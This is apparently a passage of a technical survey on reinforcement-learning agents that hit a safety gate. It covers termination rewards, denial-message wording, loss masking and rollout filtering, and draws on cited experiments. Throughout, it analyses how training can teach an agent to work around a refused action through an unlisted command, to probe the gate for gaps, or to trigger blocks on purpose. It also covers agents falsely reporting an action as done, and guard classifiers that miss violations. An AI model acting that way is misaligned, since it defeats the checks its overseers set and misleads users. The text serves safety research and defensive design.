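Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a task with this structure in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. An agent has 32 steps to cross a maze without touching lava. It receives −0.1 for each step before it reaches the goal and 30 for each step it spends there. An agent that never finds the goal can lose up to 3.2, so if touching lava ended the episode with a reward of 0, a lost agent would do best to walk straight into it. The researchers set the reward for that ending to −10, which removes the incentive.

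### How low the ending reward has to be

Sun and colleagues turn a constrained RL problem into an ordinary one by ending the episode as soon as the total cost exceeds its budget. They prove that both problems have the same optimal policy if the reward given at termination is low enough, because policies that stay within the budget earn the same in both versions and every other policy then does worse than the best of these. The proof covers deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps. In experiments on three navigation tasks, lower termination rewards made the agents more cautious, which reduced both violations and task reward.

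In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) end the episode when a gate blocks an action. The gate estimates the probability of an eventual disaster if the agent takes the proposed action and then hands over to a backup policy, such as braking, and the probability if the backup takes over at once. It blocks the action when the first probability exceeds the second by more than a threshold $\eta$. For example, if the proposed action has a 9% chance of leading to a crash, the backup has a 2% chance and the threshold is 5 percentage points, the gate blocks the action. If the backup would crash anyway, blocking doesn't help, so the gate allows the agent's action.

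After a block, the backup policy runs in the real environment, but the learner's record stops there. It contains the proposed action, a reward of −1 and a final state in which nothing more happens. Wagener and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this cut-off problem avoids blocks altogether, under two conditions on top of the negative ending reward:

- All ordinary rewards are zero or positive.
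- Wherever the gate blocks some actions, it allows at least one other.

The proof starts with a policy that sometimes triggers the gate, and shifts the probability of its blocked actions onto allowed ones. The new policy avoids the −1 and continues where the old one stopped, which can't lower its reward because the remaining rewards are never negative. If the ending reward is 0 instead, some optimal policy still avoids blocks, but others may not. The step penalties in the example above violate the condition that rewards are never negative, which is why −1 wasn't low enough there.

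Real training finds only approximately optimal policies. For a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the cut-off problem, Wagener and colleagues bound two quantities with the gate removed. Its reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

$$\left(|r_{\text{end}}| + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) P + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is a discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger the gate. Its probability of disaster, also discounted, exceeds that of the same policy with the gate on by at most $\varepsilon / |r_{\text{end}}|$.

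The safety bound is weak when the ending reward is only slightly negative. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, the total can reach 100. A policy that is 1 point short of the best has learned the task very well, but with an ending reward of −1 the bound still allows an extra disaster probability of 1, which is no guarantee. An ending reward of −10 reduces this to 0.1. If $P$ is 1%, it raises the first term of the reward bound only from 1.01 to 1.10. That increase is small in theory, but the extra caution that Sun and colleagues observed suggests that very low ending rewards do more harm in practice.

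### Gates that leave no way out

Wagener and colleagues tested their method using PPO on two simulated robots. One earned reward by following a circle at speed while staying inside a smaller region. The other, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. Both violated these constraints far less often during training than agents trained with standard constrained methods.

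With the gate off, the half-cheetah's safety depended on which gate it had trained with. One gate predicted the height only one step ahead. It prevented every violation during training, but the trained robot was consistently unsafe without it. The other gate planned several steps ahead, and robots trained with it stayed safe after it was removed. This result is better than those for the drones and snakes in the previous section, and it suggests that termination can teach an agent to act safely without its gate.

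Wagener and colleagues think the simpler gate failed because the robot could reach positions where every action was forbidden. By then it could no longer avoid the −1, and the reward it had collected on the way could outweigh that loss. The gate that looked further ahead intervened while the robot still had a safe option.

Tool-using agents should meet this condition more easily, since they are nearly always allowed to decline to act and give a final answer. An exception would be a gate that also checks the final answer and blocks it after the agent has read a confidential file. The agent would then be stuck, so it would have been better to block the earlier call that opened the file.

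### Malformed tool calls in Agent World Model

The closest case in language-model training is Agent World Model, a system that generates practice environments for tool-using agents, although it ends rollouts for format errors and not for safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train three sizes of the open model Qwen3 with GRPO, sampling 16 rollouts of up to 20 turns for each task. A rollout that ends normally earns 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

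A program checks each step. If the agent invents a tool, writes invalid arguments, leaves out its reasoning or ignores the required order of calls, the rollout ends with a reward of −1. If the server fails, the rollout ends with 0, since the agent may not be to blame. (In GRPO, that 0 still counts against the rollout if most of the group succeeded.)

Wang and colleagues say they stop rollouts early mainly to discourage invalid calls and to save computation on rollouts that are already broken. With the format reward, the average rollout took about 27% less time and format errors quickly became rare. Without it, the error rate was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. The comparison switched off the whole format reward, so it can't separate the effect of ending the rollout from the effect of the −1.

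The 8-billion-parameter model's score on the hallucination tests of a tool-calling benchmark also fell from 76.4 to 70.8, probably as a side effect of the rule, while the other two sizes' scores hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suspect the format reward caused the drop, because it always encourages tool use and penalizes refusals. A developer who ends episodes for safety reasons would want to check that declining a harmful request doesn't count as a violation.

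These results apply only partly to safety blocks. A program can recognize a malformed call with near certainty, and the agent can almost always write the same call correctly. But after a blocked install, the agent has to find another way to do the task, and the gate may have blocked the install by mistake. Wang and colleagues also note that their tasks assume the user has already logged in, so the tasks don't directly train agents to respect access controls. They warn that an over-eager agent could access data without authorization.

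### Both endings in the four-rollout example

In the earlier example, the gate blocked one install in rollout B and one in rollout C, and B went on to pass the tests. If the episode had ended at the block, B would not have passed the tests.

| Rollout | What happened | Reward, ending worth 0 | Advantage | Reward, ending worth −1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No block, tests pass | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
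| B | Ended at the blocked install | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| C | Ended at the blocked install | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| D | No block, tests fail | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Ending the episode with a reward of 0 is enough to make both forbidden installs less likely, whereas without termination the updates on B and C cancelled out. All of the change comes from B, which would have succeeded if it had continued. C would have failed anyway, so stopping it early did not change its reward.

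However, ending the episode this way gives a forbidden install the same reward as a failed attempt that broke no rule. If all four rollouts in a group would have failed anyway, every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing about the block from that group. The agent can therefore keep proposing forbidden calls on tasks it never solves.

Ending the episode with a reward of −1 does separate them, but it puts D above the mean, so the update reinforces an attempt that never fixed the tests. A penalty of 1 without termination left D at exactly 0. The change comes from B, which would have recovered and earned $1 - 1 = 0$ but now earns −1, lowering the mean.

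In general, if a fraction $f$ of the group passes, a fraction $b$ ends at a block, and the rest fail without one, the group's mean is $f + b\,r_{\text{end}}$. Clean failures rise above it whenever

$$b\,|r_{\text{end}}| > f$$

With an ending reward of −1, that happens whenever blocks outnumber successes. This is most likely early in training or on hard tasks, when the agent most needs to learn what success looks like.

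If the forbidden install in B comes at step 30, plain GRPO also discourages the 29 earlier steps, which may include a correct diagnosis of the failing test. Because the episode ends there, the agent never takes the later steps that could have confirmed the diagnosis.

### What the agent no longer practises

In B, the agent originally responded to the block by finding a library already in the project. When a block ends the episode, training contains no such responses. If the deployed gate returns a refusal and lets the agent continue, the agent faces a situation that this training never covered.

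Termination also makes the later stages of long tasks rarer in the training data. If the gate has an independent 5% chance of blocking each step, 36% of rollouts get through 20 steps and 13% get through 40. With a 1% chance, 67% get through 40. This effect shrinks as the agent learns to avoid blocks, but until then it gets little practice at finishing long tasks.

Sun and colleagues call this problem limited state visitation. In their maze, TD3, the off-policy method from the quadrotor experiments, succeeded in only 2 of 10 cases on both the easy and the hard version. They added a small recurrent network that summarizes the last few steps, meant to help the policy generalize to states it had rarely seen. Success rose to 10 of 10 on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one. The network helped much more when every episode began at the centre of the maze, which suggests that a simpler remedy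 for tool-using agents is starting some rollouts partway through a task, from a saved copy of the files and transcript.

How much an agent loses when a violation ends the episode depends on what it would have experienced afterward. Sun and colleagues also trained simulated robots, which learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode. Without that rule, the robots had to explore many useless positions after falling.

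Sun and colleagues prove that, in tasks with forbidden states the agent can't leave, termination also reduces the worst-case loss of reward during learning, because the agent doesn't have to explore those states. A gate that refuses a command already keeps the agent out of forbidden states. The refusal leaves the files unchanged and the task may still be solvable, so ending the episode saves computation but deprives the agent of useful experience.

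### Cutting the reward while the rollout continues

A trainer can reduce the future reward without stopping the rollout. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, argues that ending the episode at any violation is too conservative and teaches the robot nothing about recovering. It uses a termination probability $\delta$ that grows with the severity of the violation. This termination affects only the learner's expected reward, and the simulation doesn't reset.

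*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses the same method with a cap on $\delta$ for each constraint. A cap of 1 creates a hard constraint, since a severe enough violation ends all future reward. The agent can still earn some reward by recovering if the cap is lower. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the random ending with a factor that shrinks future reward smoothly as violations grow, again without resetting the simulator.

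None of these methods involved language models, but a trainer could adapt the idea to a single final reward by multiplying that reward by $1-\delta$ for every block. With $\delta = 0.5$, the rewards in the four-rollout example become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. D stays well below the mean, and B keeps some credit for its recovery. The net push on the forbidden install is −0.60 if the two calls and their contexts are alike. But as in EAPO, a forbidden call carries no penalty in a rollout that fails, and it moves a negative reward closer to zero.

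### Ending only after repeated blocks

A trainer could also let the agent continue after one or two blocked actions and end the rollout at the third. No published experiment seems to have compared such limits for language-model agents, so the argument for them relies on simpler reasoning and evidence from other tasks.

The best argument for ending the episode is that it saves computation. An agent that repeats a refused command until it runs out of turns will probably earn 0 anyway, so stopping it early takes away almost no expected reward, and the implicit penalty is close to zero. Developers can decide at which block to end the episode by measuring in their own logs how often rollouts still succeed after one, two or three blocks. If 40% succeed after one block and 2% after three, ending the episode at the third block keeps nearly all of the rollouts that recover.

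A limit does little to discourage the first forbidden call. With a limit of two, the four-rollout example is unchanged, because B and C each contain only one block. The agent can also test what the gate allows while it stays below the limit. A developer who wants fewer first attempts needs another signal, such as a small penalty on the call.

The limit on violations can depend on their severity as well as their number. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulator in which breaking a hard constraint ends the episode, as an operator would remove a misbehaving controller from a real plant, but breaking a soft constraint doesn't. The agent receives an observation about both kinds. A coding agent's gate could likewise return a message when the agent tries to install an unapproved package, but end the rollout when it tries to send passwords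 to an outside server.

Sun and colleagues provide some evidence against tolerating violations. In a driving task that allowed a cost of up to 50, they compared agents that knew their remaining budget with agents whose episode ended at the first violation. The stricter rule led to fewer violations and more reward. They also point out that this rule must fail when the only route to the goal crosses a forbidden strip once, because an agent stopped at the strip never learns what to do on the other side. For a tool-using agent, a gate that wrongly blocks a necessary call creates a similar barrier, but letting the episode continue helps only if the agent can find another route or get the call approved.

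When a gate counts blocks, the agent needs to see how many it has used. A full transcript contains the earlier refusals, but many systems shorten it. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their agents on the first tool exchange and the three most recent turns, so a refusal from ten turns earlier would have been dropped. Stating the count in each refusal, such as "second of three", keeps the total visible for a few more turns, while a running count in the fixed part of the prompt keeps it visible throughout.

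## What does an error message teach?

A denial message changes the agent's next input, so the agent can respond within the same rollout, before any weight update. In the coding example, the agent proposes to install a package from an unapproved address, reads that the address isn't on the company's list, and can then switch to an approved source.

Denial messages can therefore work without any training, and most of the evidence about them comes from agents that researchers or companies only prompted.

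### What the update changes

Write $h$ for the transcript before the refused call, $c$ for the call, $m$ for the denial message and $y$ for the agent's reply. In plain GRPO, the part of the update that concerns the refusal is

$$\hat{A}\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid h) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h, c, m)\big]$$

The gate wrote $m$, so the message has no term of its own and appears only as context for the reply.

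The message therefore has to stay in the text the model reads, even though its tokens don't count in the loss. Zhang (2025), in *Agent-as-tool*, trained a model to plan web searches while a second model carried them out. To keep the second model's output from affecting the planner's training, Zhang replaced the search results with a padding token. If a trainer blanked out denials like this and then computed the reply's probability from the blanked transcript, $m$ would disappear from the second term. The update would then reinforce switching to another source in a context that lacks the refusal that made switching sensible.

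### Whether to make the call, and what to do after a refusal

The first term in the formula affects whether the agent makes the forbidden call, and the second affects how it responds to a refusal. An outcome-only reward multiplies both by the same advantage. This works fairly well for the response, since the agent gets credit if it goes on to complete the task and none if it repeats the refused command until the turns run out. But the call gets the same credit, even though the outcome depends mostly on what the agent did afterwards.

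A helpful message can make this worse. As with penalties, let $q_1$ be the success rate of attempts that include a forbidden call and $q_0$ the success rate of attempts that don't. The outcome reward discourages the call only if $q_1 < q_0$. A better message helps more agents recover, which raises $q_1$ and weakens the only pressure against making the call.

If the message contains information that is hard to find elsewhere, $q_1$ can even exceed $q_0$. Suppose the refusal message contains the name of a company mirror that carries the package. Agents that try the forbidden address read the name and pass the tests 80% of the time, while agents that don't have to find the mirror themselves and pass 60% of the time. In a large group with equal numbers of each, the average advantage is +0.22 with the forbidden call and −0.22 without it. The agent learns to make the forbidden call to get the hint,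 much as an agent with a better fallback learns to trigger the gate.

A penalty of more than 0.2 per block would remove this incentive. A simpler fix is to give every agent the information before it acts. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how the company Cursor did this for its coding agents, which run commands inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a command can reach. The description of the shell tool now lists the limits on files, git and network access, and explains how to request more permissions.

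### Two versions of rollout B

In the original example, the agent in rollout B recovered by using a library already in the project. Now suppose it needs the package. In one version of B, it installs the package from an approved source. In the other, it downloads the same package from the forbidden address using a file-transfer command that the gate has no rule for. The tests pass in both versions.

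The table shows the rewards for a group containing both versions, with the advantages in brackets.

| Rollout | What happened | Tests only | Tests and a source check | Tests, minus 0.5 for a workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No block, tests pass | 1 (+0.82) | 1 (+1.22) | 1 (+1.12) |
| B, compliant | Block, then an approved source | 1 (+0.82) | 1 (+1.22) | 1 (+1.12) |
| B, workaround | Block, then an unlisted command | 1 (+0.82) | 0 (−0.82) | 0.5 (0) |
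| C | Block, tests fail | 0 (−1.22) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−1.12) |
| D | No block, tests fail | 0 (−1.22) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−1.12) |

If the reward depends only on the tests, the update reinforces the workaround as strongly as the compliant reply. Because the workaround follows a refusal, the agent may learn to respond to refusals by looking for another command. The update also reinforces the original forbidden install, because two of the three rollouts that contain it succeeded.

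### Rewards that distinguish compliance from a workaround

The source check in the table runs after the rollout and gives a reward of 0 if any package came from an unapproved address. It applies whichever command fetched the package, so it covers workarounds that nobody thought of. However, it only catches violations that leave a trace. If the agent reads a confidential file or sends a password to an outside server, the project's files may look normal afterwards.

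The check also does not correct the first lesson, because the forbidden install in the compliant version of B still gets +1.22 unless the trainer also penalizes the call.

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on the final state with a check on the steps. The agent handles customer service for a simulated shop. A rollout succeeds only if the database ends in the required state and the agent has given the customer the required information. An agent could reach that state without first confirming who the customer is, so a separate check subtracts 0.5 if the agent changes a record before the required authentication.

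The last column of the table applies a deduction of that size to the workaround. This reduces its advantage to 0, so the update no longer reinforces the workaround but doesn't discourage it either. In this group, only a deduction above 0.5 would make the workaround less likely. If the other four rollouts had all passed, any deduction would have been enough.

Some violations are hard to write as a rule, and for these a trainer can use a model that judges each step. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built training data for such a judge by taking an unsafe trajectory, keeping everything before the first unsafe action, and generating two safe continuations. In one, the agent declines the risky action, and in the other it recognizes the risk and continues with a safe alternative. The history is the same in every branch, so the judge has to assess the action itself. This structure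 would also fit the choice an agent faces after its action is refused, when it can comply, stop or look for a workaround.

Such judges still make many mistakes. Zheng and colleagues also tested TS-Guard, the guard model from *ToolSafe*, and found that it classified 94.4% of safe actions and 74.7% of unsafe ones correctly. Their own model's average accuracy on two step-level benchmarks was 84.8%, compared with 84.0% for TS-Guard. If a judge wrongly flags 5.6% of safe actions and its errors are independent, about 90% of rollouts with 40 safe calls will contain at least one false flag. Judging only the three calls after a refusal, when a workaround is most likely, reduces this to about 16%.

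### Credit for reporting the obstacle

Sometimes no permitted route exists, and the agent's best option is to stop and explain what it needs. If the reward depends only on passing tests, stopping to explain earns 0 while a workaround earns 1. A trainer can correct this by giving an honest report some reward $r$, but the size of $r$ matters.

Suppose a workaround would pass the tests 90% of the time, and a judge catches 75% of workarounds and reduces their reward to 0. A workaround then earns $0.9 \times 0.25 \approx 0.23$ on average, so $r$, the reward for reporting the obstacle, has to be higher than that. On tasks where a permitted route exists and works 60% of the time, $r$ also has to be below 0.6, or the agent will do better by reporting the obstacle than by trying the route.

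If a report after any refusal earns 0.3, an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task can also exploit the reward by triggering the gate on purpose and reporting the refusal. The trainer can avoid this by giving the credit only on tasks known to have no permitted solution. A trainer who rewards reports would need to watch for needless refusals and excessive requests for confirmation, two of the failures that Wang, Lu and colleagues look for.

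### Training on failed rollouts

*SENTINEL* also uses an agent's failures to train it. After every 12 batches of rollouts, a language model reads failed transcripts alongside the correct actions and identifies recurring mistakes. A second model then writes up to ten new tasks that target these mistakes. Each new task is based on a sequence of tool calls that has already run successfully in the environment, so it has a known solution. The agent trains on the original and new tasks with GRPO.

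Wang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and tested it on a retail customer-service benchmark, with customers, orders and products that were not in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Starting model | Before RL | RL on general tasks | RL including tasks built from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 74.3 | 68.1 | 78.1 |

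General RL made the fine-tuned model worse. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model may start repeating tool calls or exploiting flaws in the reward. They also found that the agent often left out a required action early in training. Later, more of its failures came from breaking the shop's policies, for example by changing an order without asking the customer to confirm.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn from tasks aimed at its own mistakes, at least in one domain. But the experiment had no safety gate and didn't vary the wording of error messages. It compared choices of tasks, so it also doesn't show how much the authentication check contributed.

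A developer could apply the method to refusals by generating pairs of tasks. In one task an approved source has the package, and in the other none does. The agent should find the source in the first and report the problem in the second, so it can't do well by always responding to a refusal in the same way.

*SENTINEL* also subtracts 0.15 each time the agent repeats an identical call, so submitting a refused command four more times would bring a total penalty of 0.6. This should discourage pointless retries. The penalty doesn't apply if the agent changes the command slightly, which is also how a workaround might begin.

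### What the wording lets the agent infer

The same refusal can leave the agent with very different information about the rule.

| Message after the refused install | What the agent can infer | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Denied" | A rule forbids something about this call | Whether the problem is the command, the package or the address |
| "Denied: this address is not an approved source" | Other commands that fetch from this address would also break the rule | Which sources are approved |
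| "Denied: use the company mirror" | One source that should work | Why the first call was refused and what else the rule covers |
| "Connection timed out" | The network may have failed | That there is a rule at all |

An agent that receives only a bare denial has to experiment. Suppose only one of the three parts of the call is the problem, and the agent changes them one at a time in random order. One time in three, it will receive three refusals in a row, counting the first, and a limit of three would end the rollout before it finds an allowed call. This search also looks the same as testing the gate for gaps. If changing the command gets the forbidden download through, the agent has found a workaround, and a reward based only on tests reinforces it.

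Explaining why an action was blocked solves most of this, provided the explanation describes the rule rather than how the gate checks for violations. An agent that reads "this text matches a blocked pattern" can infer that writing the address differently might work. Naming an alternative gets the task finished fastest. *MENTOR* does something similar with its prompt shield, which returns both the rule and a suggested call. If the message names an alternative without the rule, the agent may learn what to use in place of one package but not what to do about the next blocked package.

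Disguising a refusal as an ordinary fault is probably the worst choice for training. After a timeout, it is reasonable to retry, try another download command or look for another copy of the file, but some of these are workarounds if the timeout was really a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real fault that led to similar behaviour. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and a gate blocked the attempt. If the failed upload had been a disguised refusal, Claude could not have known that it should stop.

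The best data on the wording of feedback come from *ToolSafe*, which compared two kinds of feedback from the same guard. One gave only a safety rating for the proposed call. The other also included the guard's analysis of the history and its findings on the user's request and any link to an attack. The agent, Qwen2.5-14B, was prompted with the feedback but not trained on it.

| Feedback | Planted attacks that succeeded (%) | User tasks completed (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
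|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| Safety rating only | 26.0 | 52.5 | 79.5 |
| Full output | 7.0 | 58.1 | 95.5 |

The rating alone achieved about three quarters of the reduction in successful attacks, but hardly changed the number of completed tasks. The fuller message improved both. The experiment didn't test messages that name an alternative or imitate a fault.

Haugland reports a similar improvement at Cursor but gives no figures. Agents often reran a failing command without requesting the permissions it needed. Cursor then changed the tool results to name the sandbox limit that caused the failure and, in some cases, recommend asking for more permissions. Agents recovered better and scored higher on the company's internal tests. This was also a change to the agents' input, not to their training.

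### Feedback compared with stopping the agent

A developer could stop the agent at the first unsafe call instead of deciding how to word an error message. *ToolSafe* compared stopping the agent with returning feedback, using TS-Guard in both cases. The agents worked on ordinary tasks while attackers tried to divert them with injected instructions. The next table shows results from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the direct-injection part of ASB. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of user tasks completed.

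| Agent | Response to an unsafe call | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56.2 / 26.9 | 82.3 / 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | Stop | 1.0 / 20.8 | 5.5 / 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | Feedback | 1.2 / 42.8 | 6.8 / 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 17.6 / 42.6 | 95.3 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Stop | 1.1 / 36.5 | 5.8 / 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Feedback | 1.8 / 42.7 | 7.3 / 30.0 |

Feedback let through slightly more attacks than stopping the agent did, but agents completed many more tasks with it. GPT-4o even did better with feedback than with no guard, presumably because the message brought it back to the user's task after an injected instruction had diverted it. The comparison is imperfect because the system that stopped the agent also used a separate filter on its inputs.

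The benefit depended on the guard's accuracy, since a clear explanation doesn't help much if the verdict is wrong. When ToolSafe's researchers used feedback from another guard, ShieldAgent-THU, Qwen2.5-14B completed only 26.4% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 42.6% with no guard. Zheng and colleagues, again without training the agent, adjusted their guard's training to balance its errors on safe and unsafe actions. The guarded agent's task completion on AgentDojo rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while successful attacks rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

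*ToolSafe* also measured how random the agent's word choices were. Without a guard, the agent's output became more predictable as a task went on. Feedback made it less predictable at risky steps. If the same happens during RL, it could help GRPO, which needs different replies to the same refusal so it can compare them. But more variety also makes a rollout more likely to find a workaround, so the reward function must be able to detect workarounds.

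### What coding agents read after a refusal

The error messages in two widely used coding agents include instructions as well as reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks risky calls before they run. When the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives a tool result with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

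Anthropic gives false blocks as one reason for letting the agent continue. In tests on the company's own traffic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. If errors at that rate were independent, a session with 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false block. When a false block returns an error message, the agent usually only has to retry. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so it would probably miss some attempts to work around a block too.

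OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar gate in the coding agent Codex, distinguishes a denial from an ordinary sandbox error. After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. It may continue only with a substantially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer path after four of these refusals and asked the user after the other three. The snapshot is too small to estimate a rate, and it has no category for workarounds.

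These accounts describe how deployed agents respond to such messages, not what an agent learns if RL continues with them. An outcome-only reward could undo the instruction's effect. If the refusal forbids workarounds and the workaround version of B still earns a reward of 1, the update reinforces disobeying an instruction the agent has just read.

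## What happens when blocked actions are dropped without a signal?

A trainer can drop a blocked action without giving a penalty, a substitute or an explanation. In a silent no-op, the agent gets no signal that the action was blocked. Loss masking leaves the blocked turn out of the training update, and rollout filtering leaves out the whole rollout.

The table shows what happens to rollout B from the coding example, where the gate blocked an install and the agent then passed the tests.

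| Practice | What the agent reads after the block | What the update uses from B |
|---|---|---|
| Silent no-op | An empty result | Everything the agent wrote |
| Loss masking | Whatever the gate returns | Everything except the blocked turn |
| Rollout filtering | Whatever the gate returns | Nothing |

### Silence towards the agent

Many shell commands, such as those that copy files, print nothing when they succeed, so an agent that gets an empty result has some reason to think its command worked. An empty result can also mean that a search found no matches or that the tool failed. A command blocked without a signal returns the same empty result, so the agent can't tell that it was blocked.

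If the gate silently drops the install in the coding example, the agent assumes the package is there, imports it and gets an error. It may then repeat the install, look for a second copy of Python or rewrite the import, none of which can help. If the gate silently drops an email, there may be no later error, and the agent tells the user it sent the message. Unless the reward depends on the email, a rollout that ends with this false report can still receive the full reward, and the update then makes the report more likely.

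The model may also invent a result. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. They stopped the model after each complete block of code and always inserted the real output, to keep it from making up its own. An empty result is probably less effective than an explicit refusal at keeping the model from inventing one.

*SWE-Master* (2026) trains coding agents and, during RL, blocks the commands "git log" and "git show" because a project's history can reveal the solution to the task. The agent receives a message that these commands are not allowed and that it should use something else. If the commands had returned nothing, the agent might have concluded that the project had no recorded history.

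An agent still has some incentive to avoid blocked calls when they are dropped silently, because each one uses up a turn. In the experiments by Abel and colleagues, staying in place lowered the agent's return even without a penalty, because the agent discounted later rewards. People who train language models often don't discount rewards, and Xue and colleagues didn't either. Without discounting, a wasted turn lowers the reward only if the agent later runs out of turns. If the limit is 40 turns and the task takes 25, the agent can make 15 blocked calls without losing any reward. This incentive is also unrelated to harm, since a fruitless search wastes a turn just as an attempt to read someone's passwords does.

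Even when the agent runs out of turns, the update may only weakly discourage the repeated calls. Standard GRPO averages the loss over each rollout's tokens, so each token in a longer rollout counts for less. According to *Algorithm Design*, the documentation for the web-agent training system AsyncWebRL, failed rollouts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. If steps are equally long, a step in the average failure counts about 41% as much as a step in the average success. AsyncWebRL corrects this by dividing by a constant instead of the rollout's length. *DAPO* (2025), an RL method for reasoning models, also gives every token equal weight, partly because the standard average failed to suppress repetitive text in long answers.

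### Masking the blocked turn

The usual rule is to train on everything the model wrote, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL for language models, applies it to tool calls as well. Masking a blocked turn is an exception to this rule, so the trainer needs to know exactly which tokens belong to that turn. Hugging Face recommends building the mask as the rollout grows, when these boundaries are known. Reconstructing them afterwards from the text is error-prone, because converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens.

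Masking the blocked turn leaves the rest of rollout B with its advantage of +1, so the agent still learns from its recovery. This is the main reason to mask. But the update also reinforces any other turns in B that prepared for the forbidden install or assumed it had worked. For example, the agent may have written the unapproved address into a configuration file two turns earlier. After a silent no-op, it may also end with a summary claiming that it installed the package.

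In C, which failed, the mask removes a push against the forbidden install. It doesn't remove all the pressure on the call, though, because the model's probabilities must add up to one, and any update to the alternatives also affects the call. Suppose that at some point the agent makes the forbidden call with probability $p$ and otherwise takes a permitted route. As before, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the success rates with and without the call. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the expected update to this choice is

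$$(q_1 - q_0)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

If the trainer masks the call, only the permitted route still counts. Its average advantage is its success rate minus the overall mean, or $q_0 - [\,p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0\,] = p\,(q_0 - q_1)$. The agent takes this route with probability $1-p$, and $\nabla_\theta \log(1-p) = -\nabla_\theta\, p/(1-p)$, so the expected update becomes

$$p\,(q_1 - q_0)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

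Masking preserves the direction of the task reward's effect on the call but multiplies its size by $p$, the probability that the agent makes the call. If the agent makes the call 5% of the time, masking removes 95% of the effect. This helps when the reward would have encouraged the call, as when a refusal contains a useful hint, and hurts when the reward would have discouraged it.

The closest experiment comes from supervised fine-tuning. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) trained agents for remote sensing (analyzing satellite and aerial images) on successful transcripts that contained mistakes. It masked the mistaken turns and kept the error messages and recoveries, which helped models of two sizes. Supervised training makes every unmasked token more likely, so an unmasked mistake can only teach the model to repeat it. In RL, a mistake in a failed rollout gets a negative advantage, and masking the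 mistake removes that correction. The result is therefore stronger evidence for keeping recoveries than for masking blocked calls.

### Discarding the whole rollout

To see what filtering does, write $C$ for the set of rollouts $\tau$ without a block and $P$ for the probability that a rollout is in that set. The trainer discards all other rollouts and uses the average reward of the remaining ones, $b = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, as the baseline. Before the division by the standard deviation, the expected update per sampled rollout is

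$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_C\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] = \nabla_\theta\big(P\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]\big) - b\,\nabla_\theta P$$

where $\mathbf{1}_C$ is 1 for an unblocked rollout and 0 for a blocked one. By the product rule, the first term on the right equals $P\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]\,\nabla_\theta P$. The second part of that sum cancels against the baseline term, which leaves

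$$P\;\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

The update raises the success rate among unblocked rollouts. The part that cancelled was the only one that trained the agent to get blocked less often, so the update neither encourages nor discourages blocks. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same objective for PPO when the trainer discards truncated rollouts, meaning those that hit a length limit before the model finished.

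Dropping blocked rollouts can push an agent towards the blocked action rather than leave it indifferent. Suppose half of an agent's rollouts go smoothly and pass, and the other half run into a missing package. The agent can then look for a permitted solution, which works 20% of the time, or try a forbidden install, after which the trainer discards the rollout. If it always looks for a permitted solution, 60% of its rollouts pass. If it always tries the forbidden install, half of its rollouts trigger the gate and are discarded, and all the remaining ones pass. The filtered update therefore favours the forbidden install, because failed searches for a permitted solution get a negative advantage while discarded rollouts get none.

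In the four-rollout example, only A and D remain. Their rewards are 1 and 0, so their advantages are still +1 and −1. Without the filter, the updates from B and C on the forbidden install cancel, so the net update on it is zero either way. But with the filter, the agent no longer learns from B's recovery.

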